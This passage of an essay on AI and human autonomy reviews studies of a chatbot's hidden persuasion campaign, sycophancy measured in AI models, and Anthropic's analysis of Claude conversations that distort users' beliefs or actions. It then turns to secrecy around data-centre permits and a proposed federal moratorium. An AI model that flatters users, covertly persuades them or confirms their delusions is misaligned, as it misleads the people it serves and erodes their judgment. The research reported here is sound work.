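The hidden campaign had few openings. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page because progress was so slow. The argument also did little to persuade the people it reached, with an estimated effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be too weak, since the sentences about basic income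 came to about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also seem to have sensed something, as they rated the chatbot slightly more biased than other users did and were less willing to recommend it.

This is good news about the kind of persuasion that threatens autonomy most. The open conversation was about ten times as powerful, but the people in it could tell what the chatbot was doing. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that the study has limits in both directions. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and picked a subject on which few people have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. But they also kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade. A company that slanted its chatbot on everything for years might persuade people more, although outsiders would also have a better chance of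 detecting the slant by asking the chatbot the same questions over time.

### Flattery

Chatbots can learn to flatter users without anyone planning it, whereas persuasion normally requires somebody to want a particular result. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree sycophancy.

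Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 AI models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models' replies contradicted that verdict about half the time.

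The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version made to flatter them. Afterwards these people were more certain that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and trusted it more. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain the results.

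These are stated intentions about fairly minor quarrels, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The comparison is also between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether talking to either is worse than brooding alone or asking a loyal friend, who may flatter too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) concludes that, over time, flattering AI also makes dealing with other people feel like harder work.

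Flattery is an awkward case for theories of autonomy. A user asks a chatbot about a quarrel and gets an answer she likes, from a system she would choose again. On Frankfurt's account, her endorsement counts in favour of her being autonomous. But she wanted an outside view, and she thinks she got one. She would probably trust the chatbot less if she learned that it would have agreed with almost anything, so its influence fails Dworkin's condition.

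### Handing over choices that depend on values

Whether to forgive a brother, unlike the boiling point of ethanol, depends on who is asking. A chatbot will answer either question, and its answer about the brother will reflect some view of what families owe each other. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how the model acquires values from its training and its developer's decisions, and how a user who didn't choose those values may adopt them without noticing if she treats the answer as neutral information. If she acts on the answer, her life changes a little, and that change affects what she asks next.

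The largest study of this is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. The study looks for what the researchers call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

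- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or
- her actions are misaligned with her values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but come away from the conversation thinking that economic needs should come first, because the assistant pressured her without her noticing. Or she might know the facts and still want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment, which then doesn't express her position. All three could also happen in reverse, to someone who would favour the development if she thought it through.

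### Why "potential" is not harm

The researchers couldn't see what users really valued or what they did after the conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation had features that could lead to it. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. Every consultation has that potential, but a good doctor doesn't disempower anyone.

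To protect users' privacy, other AI models analysed the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case of reality distortion potential, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. In a severe case of action distortion potential, a user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

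Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer still. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. The researchers did not count vulnerability as a form of disempowerment, but they found more disempowerment potential where users were more vulnerable. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

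A smaller number of conversations showed signs of actual harm. The researchers found that in 0.048%, a user adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users acted on the chatbot's suggestions in ways that went against their values. Many of these users sent a message it had drafted and immediately regretted it, in some cases saying "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret a message don't usually tell the chatbot.

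### One in 1,000 conversations

Even a low rate, such as one in 1,000, amounts to 100,000 conversations a day if a chatbot has 100 million. Using their own figures, Sharma and colleagues calculate that about 76,000 conversations a day have severe reality distortion potential and about 300,000 involve a severely vulnerable user.

These numbers are an illustration. The 100 million is a cautious assumption for a service as large as ChatGPT, and the rates come from Claude, which has different users and responds differently. The sum also counts conversations, not people, and one person in a long crisis might account for dozens of them. At such low rates, small errors matter a great deal. If the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce about 50,000 of the 76,000. The model's ratings were within one level of severity of human ratings more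 than 95% of the time, which doesn't rule out errors of this size. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that belonged in the study, which pushes the estimate down.

The figures are most useful for comparing kinds of conversation. If these patterns really are many times more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software, a developer knows to look for them there.

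### The rise during 2025 and the approval ratings

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues examined another set of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. More conversations about personal subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and they may have changed during the year. For instance, as the chatbot made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

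Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average. The researchers suggest that this could give developers a bad incentive if they train models on such ratings, or that people may have a strong wish to defer. Where there were signs of actual harm, users who had acted against their values gave far fewer thumbs up than average, presumably because they regretted what they had done, but users who had taken up false beliefs gave more. So approval ratings are a poor guide to reality distortion in particular, because the people most affected don't know that anything has gone wrong.

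The incentive may be weaker in practice than the ratings suggest. The researchers also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. They used 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers. Choosing the model's highest-scoring answers did not much change how often disempowering answers appeared.

### Star navigation and deference

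Krook treats lost skills and delegated decisions as losses of autonomy in themselves. Sharma and colleagues disagree with him on both. In their view, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on it. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no less able to go where she wants. They also think deference need not be disempowering, since children defer to their parents and some adults freely choose relationships in which another person decides.

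This seems right, and it means that much of the evidence doesn't bear on autonomy. For most adults, doing fractions is a skill like navigating by the stars. A doctor who misses more adenomas is worse at her job, which matters very much to her patients, but her values and judgment are still her own. The studies that bear most directly on autonomy are those in which people judged their own quarrels less fairly or sent messages they didn't mean.

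The definition also has gaps. It covers what happens to a person in a given situation but not her capacities, so someone whose assistant always represented her correctly would count as fully empowered even if she could no longer decide anything without it. Krook's perfectly aligned AI is exactly this case. Sharma and colleagues partly agree with him, because they believe each person has to discover her own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for hers may disempower her even if it is meant to help her. Oshana would presumably object too.

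The test also leaves the problem of the hypnotist unsolved, because it measures only whether a judgment fits the person's values. If years of conversation with an AI slowly changed those values, the person's later judgments would still fit them, and a study of single conversations would not detect the change.

Krook is wrong that every delegated decision reduces autonomy, but he has a point about nearly complete delegation. A person using GPS still picks the destination. If she also let a machine pick her destinations, and no longer knew how she would choose between them, she would have lost autonomy that the GPS user still has. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment consider what would happen if a whole society did this.

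### Design remedies

The simplest remedy is a chatbot that doesn't give the whole answer. Several companies offer a study mode that responds with guiding questions, and in a field experiment with high-school students, a tutor of this kind prevented the drop in later exam results that followed unrestricted use of ChatGPT. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe et al., 2026) reviews this work and reports two drawbacks. Weaker students can become discouraged when they don't get answers, and anyone can switch to another chatbot that gives them.

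Maier and colleagues tested a less restrictive approach. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions, most with an assistant that gave full answers only on request, and then took a test without it. Between problems, some participants got feedback on how much help they had been asking for and what this meant for their skills. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of success in the test by about half. Another group could earn up to ten times as many points by using less help, but this made no detectable difference. The feedback result is encouraging for such a simple remedy, but it comes from one short session, and people may learn to ignore such messages as they ignore cookie notices.

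A related idea is to make users stop and think before they accept an AI's suggestions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that first proposed a plan. Of the methods tested, making them examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't add to their mental effort. Explaining the AI's reasoning is a more popular remedy, but according to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier studies found that explanations alone don't reduce overreliance. Presenting the AI as having its own values did make people rely on it less when writing, perhaps because it reminded them that the text reflected a point of view.

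Sometimes the best design may be one without AI. In *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026), 267 people each used a specially designed AI coach, an ordinary chatbot or a handbook. The coach reduced fear more than the ordinary chatbot did, but handbook users felt more capable than users of either AI tool. In interviews, participants said they had wanted an overview before specific advice, but a chatbot gives its advice one turn at a time.

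Nearly all these remedies concern skills or the quality of work, where a researcher can check the answers. There is much less evidence on how to stop people handing over choices about their own lives. Sharma and colleagues suggest training models on how users fare in the long run instead of on instant ratings, and having the assistant check in with users periodically. They also suggest assistants that remember a user's values, which might make the assistant's drafts more faithful to the user but could also make it easier for the user to stop thinking about what to write. Nobody seems to have tested any of these proposals for this purpose. A developer that adopted them might also lose customers to one that didn't, because people like being told they are right.

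### The messages case again

Users in the Claude study most often handed over their actions in personal relationships, and they most often did so by having the chatbot write the whole message. Some users asked for the next line dozens of times in one conversation. The woman in the messages case therefore fits a common pattern in the data. Her conversations would very likely count as having the potential for disempowerment, but that doesn't settle whether she has lost anything.

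She could use the three-part definition to ask whether she still knows how her friend is doing, rather than only what the assistant has summarised. She could also ask whether she decided what to tell him before she read the draft, and whether she would stand by the message that went out. If the answers are yes, the assistant is acting as a secretary, and her fading skill at writing letters may be no greater a loss than the skill of navigating by the stars.

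It could still be more of a loss than that, because many people find out what they think by writing it down. If she is one of them, writing to her friend helps her understand what he means to her, and losing that skill would disempower her. In the fraction experiments, people who asked for answers did worse afterwards than people who asked for hints. This is weak evidence that she might do better to write the first draft herself and ask the assistant what is wrong with it, since nobody has run that experiment on letters.

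She also can't judge this just by whether she is satisfied or whether her opinions have changed. Users in the Claude study were often pleased with conversations that had a high potential for disempowerment, and the petition studies suggest that a chatbot can change what people do without much changing what they think. A better check would be for her sister to ask about something in last week's message. If the woman can explain why she said it, Westlund would count the message as hers.

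## The argument from consent: who decides whether AI is built

The woman in the messages case can stop using her assistant whenever she likes. People who live beside a new data centre can't do anything similar, because it will probably stand there for decades whether or not any of them ever opens a chatbot. Many opponents therefore base their case on permission. Their argument goes roughly like this:

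1. People who will bear large and lasting effects of a decision should have a say in it.
2. A few companies set the course of AI, and developers often arrange data centres in secret. They use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid local officials to reveal what they are negotiating, and shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and hide who the developer is.
3. A building permit is one of the few points at which residents can refuse.
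4. So when residents refuse a permit, they recover some collective self-government.

This argument doesn't depend on AI being harmful. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases could accept all four steps, just as a patient can refuse an operation that would do her good. Much of the disagreement is over what "effects" means. A data centre affects its neighbours through noise, water use and electricity bills, while the AI it runs affects people everywhere, and the two groups have different claims to a say.

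### Taylor, Humans First and Pope Leo

In May 2026 the writer Astra Taylor and the environmental organiser Saul Levin published an essay in the Guardian arguing that the fight against data centres was about democracy as well as technology. In The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, an interview about the essay, Taylor said that in a democracy people help decide the conditions they live under and aren't ruled by the very rich. She said nobody had asked the public whether it wanted AI at work or in search results. She doesn't think data centres are inherently bad. She values the fight because it gives people without money or political connections what she called, in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, a "chokepoint" where they can make the industry deal with them.

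Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* also appeals to consent. It complains of backroom deals and "no informed consent", but rejects a national moratorium and defends each community's right to protect itself. This respects consent better than a ban does, since a town that wants a data centre can have one. It fits less well with the page's warning of "existential risk" from the systems that companies train in these buildings, because one county's permission isn't enough if its data centre could help to kill people in every other county.

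Pope Leo's version rests on subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the level closest to the people they affect. In paragraph 70 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he says this keeps people from "being presented with decisions that have already been taken". Catholics have often used the principle against overbearing governments. In the next paragraph, Leo argues that big technology companies are the highest level in digital matters because they control the conditions of everyday life. He then asks states and international institutions to make rules that give local communities, schools and associations a voice. These paragraphs concern platforms, data and algorithms. They call for transparency and participation but don't mention a right to refuse, so while they strongly support the first premise, they only partly support the conclusion.

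### Beaver Dam, Wisconsin

A few companies dominate AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the capacity they use, so the companies that own the computers aren't the only ones directing AI's development, but counting the developers adds only a few more companies.

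For the secrecy, the best-documented case is Meta's $1 billion data centre in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* gives this sequence of events:

- On 1 December 2023, the city's economic development corporation signed an NDA with a shell company called Balloonist LLC. The corporation could not even disclose that the project existed.
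- In July 2024, the city council voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. Neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data centre.
- In November 2024, the council created a special tax district to help fund the development. The agreement mentioned a data centre, but the agenda and minutes again did not.
- In February 2025, the corporation announced a "potential data center project" with a company it didn't name.
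- In April 2025, a news report identified Meta as the likely company. Meta confirmed this eight months later.

Meta then posted on Facebook that it was honoured to have joined the community. The first reply, from a resident, was "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this."

Trent Campbell, the head of the development corporation, said the city had been as transparent as it could. He pointed out that state officials had picked the site for a large development as early as 2019, and that for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the data centre would go ahead. That reasonably explains the silence in the first few months, but it is less convincing for November 2024, when the council was setting up the tax district.

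Beaver Dam closely resembles the town case, where the strength of the residents' complaint depended on whether they had a real chance to refuse. For 14 months people in Beaver Dam had no chance to refuse, and by the time residents heard of the project, the council had already made two of the main decisions.

Menomonie, in the same state, had also signed an NDA with Balloonist, and its council had changed the zoning rules so that "warehousing" included data centres. But residents learned of the project in time. The mayor put it on hold two months after the announcement, and in January 2026 the council reversed the zoning change, so residents largely regained the say they had partly lost for over a year.

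### Why developers want secrecy

The practice is common. The sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 cases they examined in Virginia. Quartz (2026) reports that NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found both NDAs and apparent shell companies in most of them. In Louisiana, reporters obtained at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, though some covered other kinds of project.

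Developers give several reasons for using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Stacie McDonald, who helps developers deal with residents, said in Saxena's *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (2026) that a company comparing sites doesn't want rival towns to know which properties it is considering. It may also want to protect engineering designs and the names of possible tenants. Wes Cummins, who runs the developer Applied Digital, gave a legal reason in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). His company is publicly traded, so an official who knows about an unannounced campus could break insider-trading law without realising it. Cummins admitted that NDAs feel "sneaky to people".

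Secrecy can also help developers get better deals on land and subsidies, or play one location off against another, according to *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) by Uptime Institute, an industry research body. Town officials who can't ask the next county what it has offered may give away a tax break that the developer didn't need.

A very large data centre project doesn't require secrecy, as one case in Louisiana shows. Officials in West Feliciana Parish agreed to a $10 billion data centre without NDAs, and posted the contract, the land appraisals and the water and power agreements on the parish website. Residents know what the tax incentives are, though they still worry about them and about water and noise. In nearby Rapides Parish, officials negotiated under NDAs for Applied Digital's $3.6 billion campus at Boyce, and the head of the state's development agency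 said that without NDAs its work "just doesn't happen". One case can't show that every developer would accept the openness of West Feliciana.

Some of the largest builders have since said they would stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft did so in March 2026, Amazon in October, and OpenAI in the week of the midterm elections. Saxena notes that the pledges don't always bind partners and contractors. In Wisconsin, for example, one OpenAI project still depends on two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state agency.

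### The council that voted 12–0

Defenders of these deals can point out that residents consented through the people they elected. Beaver Dam's council voted unanimously for the preliminary agreement. Voters who dislike the result can also remove the council, as they did in Festus.

The reply is that voters can hold a representative to account only for what they know about. A council that votes in public on an unnamed "project" follows the procedure but prevents voters from objecting while they could still affect the decision. Voting the council out afterwards doesn't cancel the contract. In Boyce, resident Robert Maddox told the board that negotiated the deal, "Our politicians were elected to represent us, not to represent industry." The state had created that board, so residents' control over it was already indirect.

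This reply works only against secret deals. If a council announces a data centre, publishes the terms, holds hearings and then approves it, opponents have had a chance to be heard. AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, reports that all non-disclosure agreements in Pima County, Arizona, now expire 90 days before a county body votes, and the county must then disclose every detail. Developers can keep their secrets while they compare sites, and residents get three months to read the deal and organise. Such a rule would resolve most of the complaint about secrecy without blocking any data centres.

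### A say or a veto

The first premise gives affected people a say, but the conclusion requires a veto, and many people who would grant them a say would not grant them a veto. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that giving a vote to everyone a decision might affect, taken strictly, gives nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. This is a problem for a town that wants to refuse AI on behalf of the world. If AI's effects on jobs and children give people a claim to decide, then patients far from Beaver Dam who might benefit from AI-designed drugs have a claim too.

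Critics call people who use local vetoes in this way NIMBYs, from "not in my backyard". In the usual example, each suburb has some reason to refuse a block of flats, and after enough refusals the region has too few homes. A data centre may hold a hospital's records or run a company's payroll as well as chatbots. Pope Leo anticipates this charge in paragraph 73, saying that subsidiarity without solidarity becomes "merely the protection of particular interests".

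Opponents have a fairly good answer about local costs. A block of flats houses people, and an old-fashioned factory employed a lot of them. Taylor says a data centre often offers 30 to 100 permanent jobs, and only 200 are promised even at the larger campus at Boyce. When most of the gain goes elsewhere, residents aren't selfish to ask for better terms or turn the project down.

They have a weaker answer about AI itself. Taylor is right that the country never voted to have AI, but it never voted against AI either, and a series of local refusals can't settle whether it wants AI. Most towns might refuse a data centre even if most Americans wanted the country to have more of them. Consent therefore gives a town a strong claim to decide what happens within its borders, but a much weaker claim to decide how AI develops.

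### Are the water and electricity claims true?

The more a data centre affects a town, the stronger the town's claim to a say, so it matters whether opponents describe the effects accurately, and sometimes they don't. Taylor told Democracy Now! that Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, uses enough energy for two million homes. That many average American homes draw about 2.4 gigawatts. In its summary of the field, Epoch AI puts the largest AI data centre at 1.1 gigawatts, less than half as much.

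Claims about water often mislead in the same direction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly a thousandth of what the country's public water systems supply. The power plants that serve them used around twelve times as much. Direct consumption will have grown since then, and national averages are a poor guide to the effect on a dry county with one aquifer. Newer data centres often circulate the same coolant in a closed loop, which cuts water use, though cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity.

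Electricity is the more serious problem. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, yet a single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave does in ten seconds. Someone who asks 30 questions a day uses less energy than a microwave does in five minutes, so she needn't feel guilty about her queries. But the grid still has to supply the total, much of it in a few places. American data centres' electricity use grew by about 22% in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, and forecasters expect it to double or triple within ten years.

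Whether this raises household bills depends on the region and on who pays for new equipment. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley study found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises, because utilities could spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. But the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states including Virginia, attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of reserving power-plant capacity for 2025–26, more than half the total, to data centres. Much of that cost reaches customers' bills. The Lawrence Berkeley finding may not hold as demand grows, because earlier growth could evidently draw on spare capacity cheaply, and new capacity is expensive.

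Developers are partly responsible for the exaggerations. At the town hall in Boyce, officials and company representatives said an environmental study had found the impact would be negligible, then acknowledged that they wouldn't release the study. Residents who can't see the figures have to guess, and they tend to overestimate the impact when they're frightened.

### When a town says no

Consent also depends on whether a refusal can stop a project. In August 2025, after months of protest, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data centre. The city had conceded on its web page, *Project Blue*, that an early NDA had left a "communication void". But Pima County's supervisors had already approved the rezoning and the sale of the land, and the developer, Beale Infrastructure, went ahead through the county. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data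 center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reports that the project was close to final approval by December. One supervisor thought the county would have grounds to block the sale only if evidence of a crime or fraud emerged. By refusing annexation, the city also gave up its chance to set terms in a development agreement.

Developers also sue towns that refuse them. Saline Township in Michigan, with about 3,000 people, voted against a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, and the settlement let them build it. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders discuss this case in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They think opponents mostly defeat early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead anyway, while well-funded projects survive. Zeewolde is an exception, where residents stopped Meta with the help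 of a national government.

When a developer does leave, it may go to a place where people have less power to resist. In a Jacobin article that Democracy Now! quotes, Holly Buck, an environmental scholar at the University at Buffalo, argues that a moratorium would be a "massive strategic blunder" for the left because industries move their harms to places with weaker rules. She would regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor replies that she likes the idea of democratic governance, but that ordinary people need leverage to get it, and protests against data centres give them some.

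The third premise also understates the other ways residents can take part. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, from the science policy group FAS, describes two enforceable tools local governments have besides refusal. An ordinance can set limits on every project of a certain kind, after a public comment period, and a contract can bind one developer to particular promises. Contracts give residents fewer chances to comment, and FAS had to search hard for the eight it describes. Residents can address the effects of AI itself through state laws, school boards and union contracts. None of these lets a few hundred people stop a billion-dollar project, which is presumably why so many residents turn to the permit process.

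### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

If developers can move to the next county, opponents have reason to want a national rule. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a federal moratorium bill on 25 March 2026, saying it would give democracy "a chance to catch up" with AI, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office.

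Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any data centre that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers data centres above 20 megawatts that either can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to one rack of servers or cool their hardware with liquid. This second definition would include some computers not used for AI, such as those that simulate weather. The bill would ban starting or continuing construction and upgrades, so companies would have to stop work on half-finished buildings. Existing data centres could keep running, but because the definition includes equipment and server racks, replacing old chips with faster ones might count as a forbidden upgrade.

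The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release,
- the economic gains from AI and robotics benefit workers, including through policies to prevent job losses and share the wealth, and
- new or upgraded data centres don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and create union jobs.

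Affected communities would also need the power to approve or reject each data centre. The bill doesn't specify whether an affected community is the town, the county or everyone on the same electric grid, and these groups could easily disagree.

One of the new laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. In practice, Congress would decide when the conditions had been met, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The list is better read as a programme of policy goals than as a legal test. Read literally, its conditions would be nearly impossible to meet, because almost any large data centre adds to emissions.

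A national ban fits the consent argument only if the nation is the community that should consent. It would override places that want a data centre, such as Harwood, on behalf of a majority elsewhere. Sanders could reply that Congress is the only body that represents everyone in the country whom AI affects. That is a good argument for national legislation, but it differs from the one residents make at zoning meetings.

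Neither version of the bill has got out of committee. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee in March. The House version, which had nine cosponsors, followed on 24 June, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) reports that several House members and two members-elect urged colleagues on 17 November to pass the bill. One was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls what the House votes on. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could still veto the bill.

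The idea has some Republican support. Josh Hawley called for a moratorium in November, after his party's losses in the midterms. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026) that Hawley had identified a real problem but that a national halt was "a blunt and economically costly response". Hasan wants developers to pay the extra costs they impose on the grid.

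### Rivals abroad

Opponents of a national halt say that other countries would build the data centres instead. To prevent this, the bill would, from the day it became law, ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires. No country has a full set of such laws, so this would be close to a worldwide ban on selling American AI chips. The ban would also cover chips already abroad if they changed hands within a country.

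Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, the ban is meant to take away the reward for holding out. But the protocol began with an agreement among governments, and the United States would be acting alone. China also makes its own AI chips, so a ban would slow countries that depend on American hardware, including allies, more than it would slow China, the rival that most worries supporters of AI.

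The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as willing to support a pause or slowdown. Both said their support depended on other countries joining in. Their statements therefore favour an international agreement but give little support to a halt by one country.

### Blocked projects and computing capacity

Opponents and developers both have reasons to say that local resistance is slowing AI. Axios wrote in *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) that it arguably already had. Projects worth $130 billion were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for the most computing capacity at one site has doubled every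 seven months since August 2024.

Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but this surge ended before most of the local campaigns began. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant, and suggests that a lull between generations of chips may explain it.

Dollars announced and capacity installed measure different things at different times, so these figures don't show that opposition has failed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, says a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. If a town refused one in 2025, the loss might not appear in the capacity figures until 2028 or 2029. SemiAnalysis also warns that newcomers often announce enormous campuses long before they have ordered the equipment, so some of the investment counted as blocked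 was never likely to be spent.

The dollar total is a loose measure because it could represent very different amounts of power. Epoch AI puts the cost of Anthropic and Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. At that rate, $130 billion would buy about 4 gigawatts. The campus at Boyce costs $3.6 billion and will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase, a rate at which $130 billion would buy nearly 11 gigawatts. The rates probably differ because the New Carlisle figure includes the chips. Either amount of power would be significant if developers had abandoned all the projects, but many are only delayed.

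Other problems delay data centres too. In February 2026 the research company Sightline estimated that 30–50% of the capacity due that year might arrive late, and Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* lists power supply and permits among the causes. Helen Kou, an analyst at BloombergNEF, told Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development?* that total capacity had risen significantly, but delays were cancelling out the time developers had hoped to save with new ways of getting power. On this evidence, local opposition has made data centres slower and more expensive to build but has so far had no visible effect on the growth of AI as a whole.

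### Using the leverage

Schneier and Sanders support the residents but think data centres are too small a target. They argue that AI companies can withstand losing a significant fraction of their proposals, and would rather debate construction than how schools, hospitals and law firms should use their products. Refusing sites would also have little effect if people began running smaller AI models on their own phones and computers. They propose taxing AI computation, regulating AI at state level and building "public AI", which governments or other public bodies would develop for public benefit.

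Brookings quotes a Vox headline with a similar diagnosis: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." If that is right, national policy on AI would serve many protesters better than another permit hearing. A law on chatbots for children, for example, would apply wherever the computers were. But Congress may take years to pass anything, while a town can vote on a permit next month.

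Taylor thinks the local fights can produce the national policy, and events have partly supported her. Three large companies gave up NDAs under pressure, and senators from both parties now want data centres to cover their own costs. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill to make data centres supply their own power. President Trump said he would have signed another, from the Republican Jon Husted, to make technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment their data centres need. But a company can concede on secrecy and electricity without changing anything about its AI.

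## The reply that AI enlarges human freedom

Critics of AI dwell on what people could lose: their sense of what they are, their own judgment, or their say over what gets built. Optimists reply that this leaves out what people gain. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain her lease and draft a letter to her landlord. She couldn't have done that five years ago, and nobody makes her do it now. An optimist would say that AI has made her freer, and could defend this with a general argument:

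1. A person is freer when she can do more of the things she has reason to value.
2. AI gives ordinary people expert help that once only the rich could buy.
3. People take this help by choice.
4. So AI, on balance, makes people freer.

Optimists who claim that AI enlarges human freedom "on balance" can admit that chatbots harm some of their users. They can also accept much of the argument that AI erodes personal autonomy, since a person can become freer without becoming more autonomous.

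### Berlin and Sen on freedom

In a 1958 lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished two kinds of liberty. A person has negative liberty to the extent that other people don't interfere with her, and positive liberty to the extent that she is her own master. Berlin did not count mere inability as a lack of liberty. He thought it would be eccentric to call a man enslaved or coerced because he was blind and couldn't read. So on Berlin's account, software that reads aloud to a blind man gives him an ability but does not change his negative liberty.

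The first premise therefore fits better with the view of the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that freedom consists largely of capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be what one has reason to value. On this view the blind man has gained freedom. But Sen also pointed out that a bicycle gives no mobility to someone who can't ride it. Likewise, whether a free chatbot account enlarges someone's freedom depends on what they can do with it. Sen thought it mattered whether people decide things for themselves, as well as what opportunities they end up with, so the argument needs its third premise.

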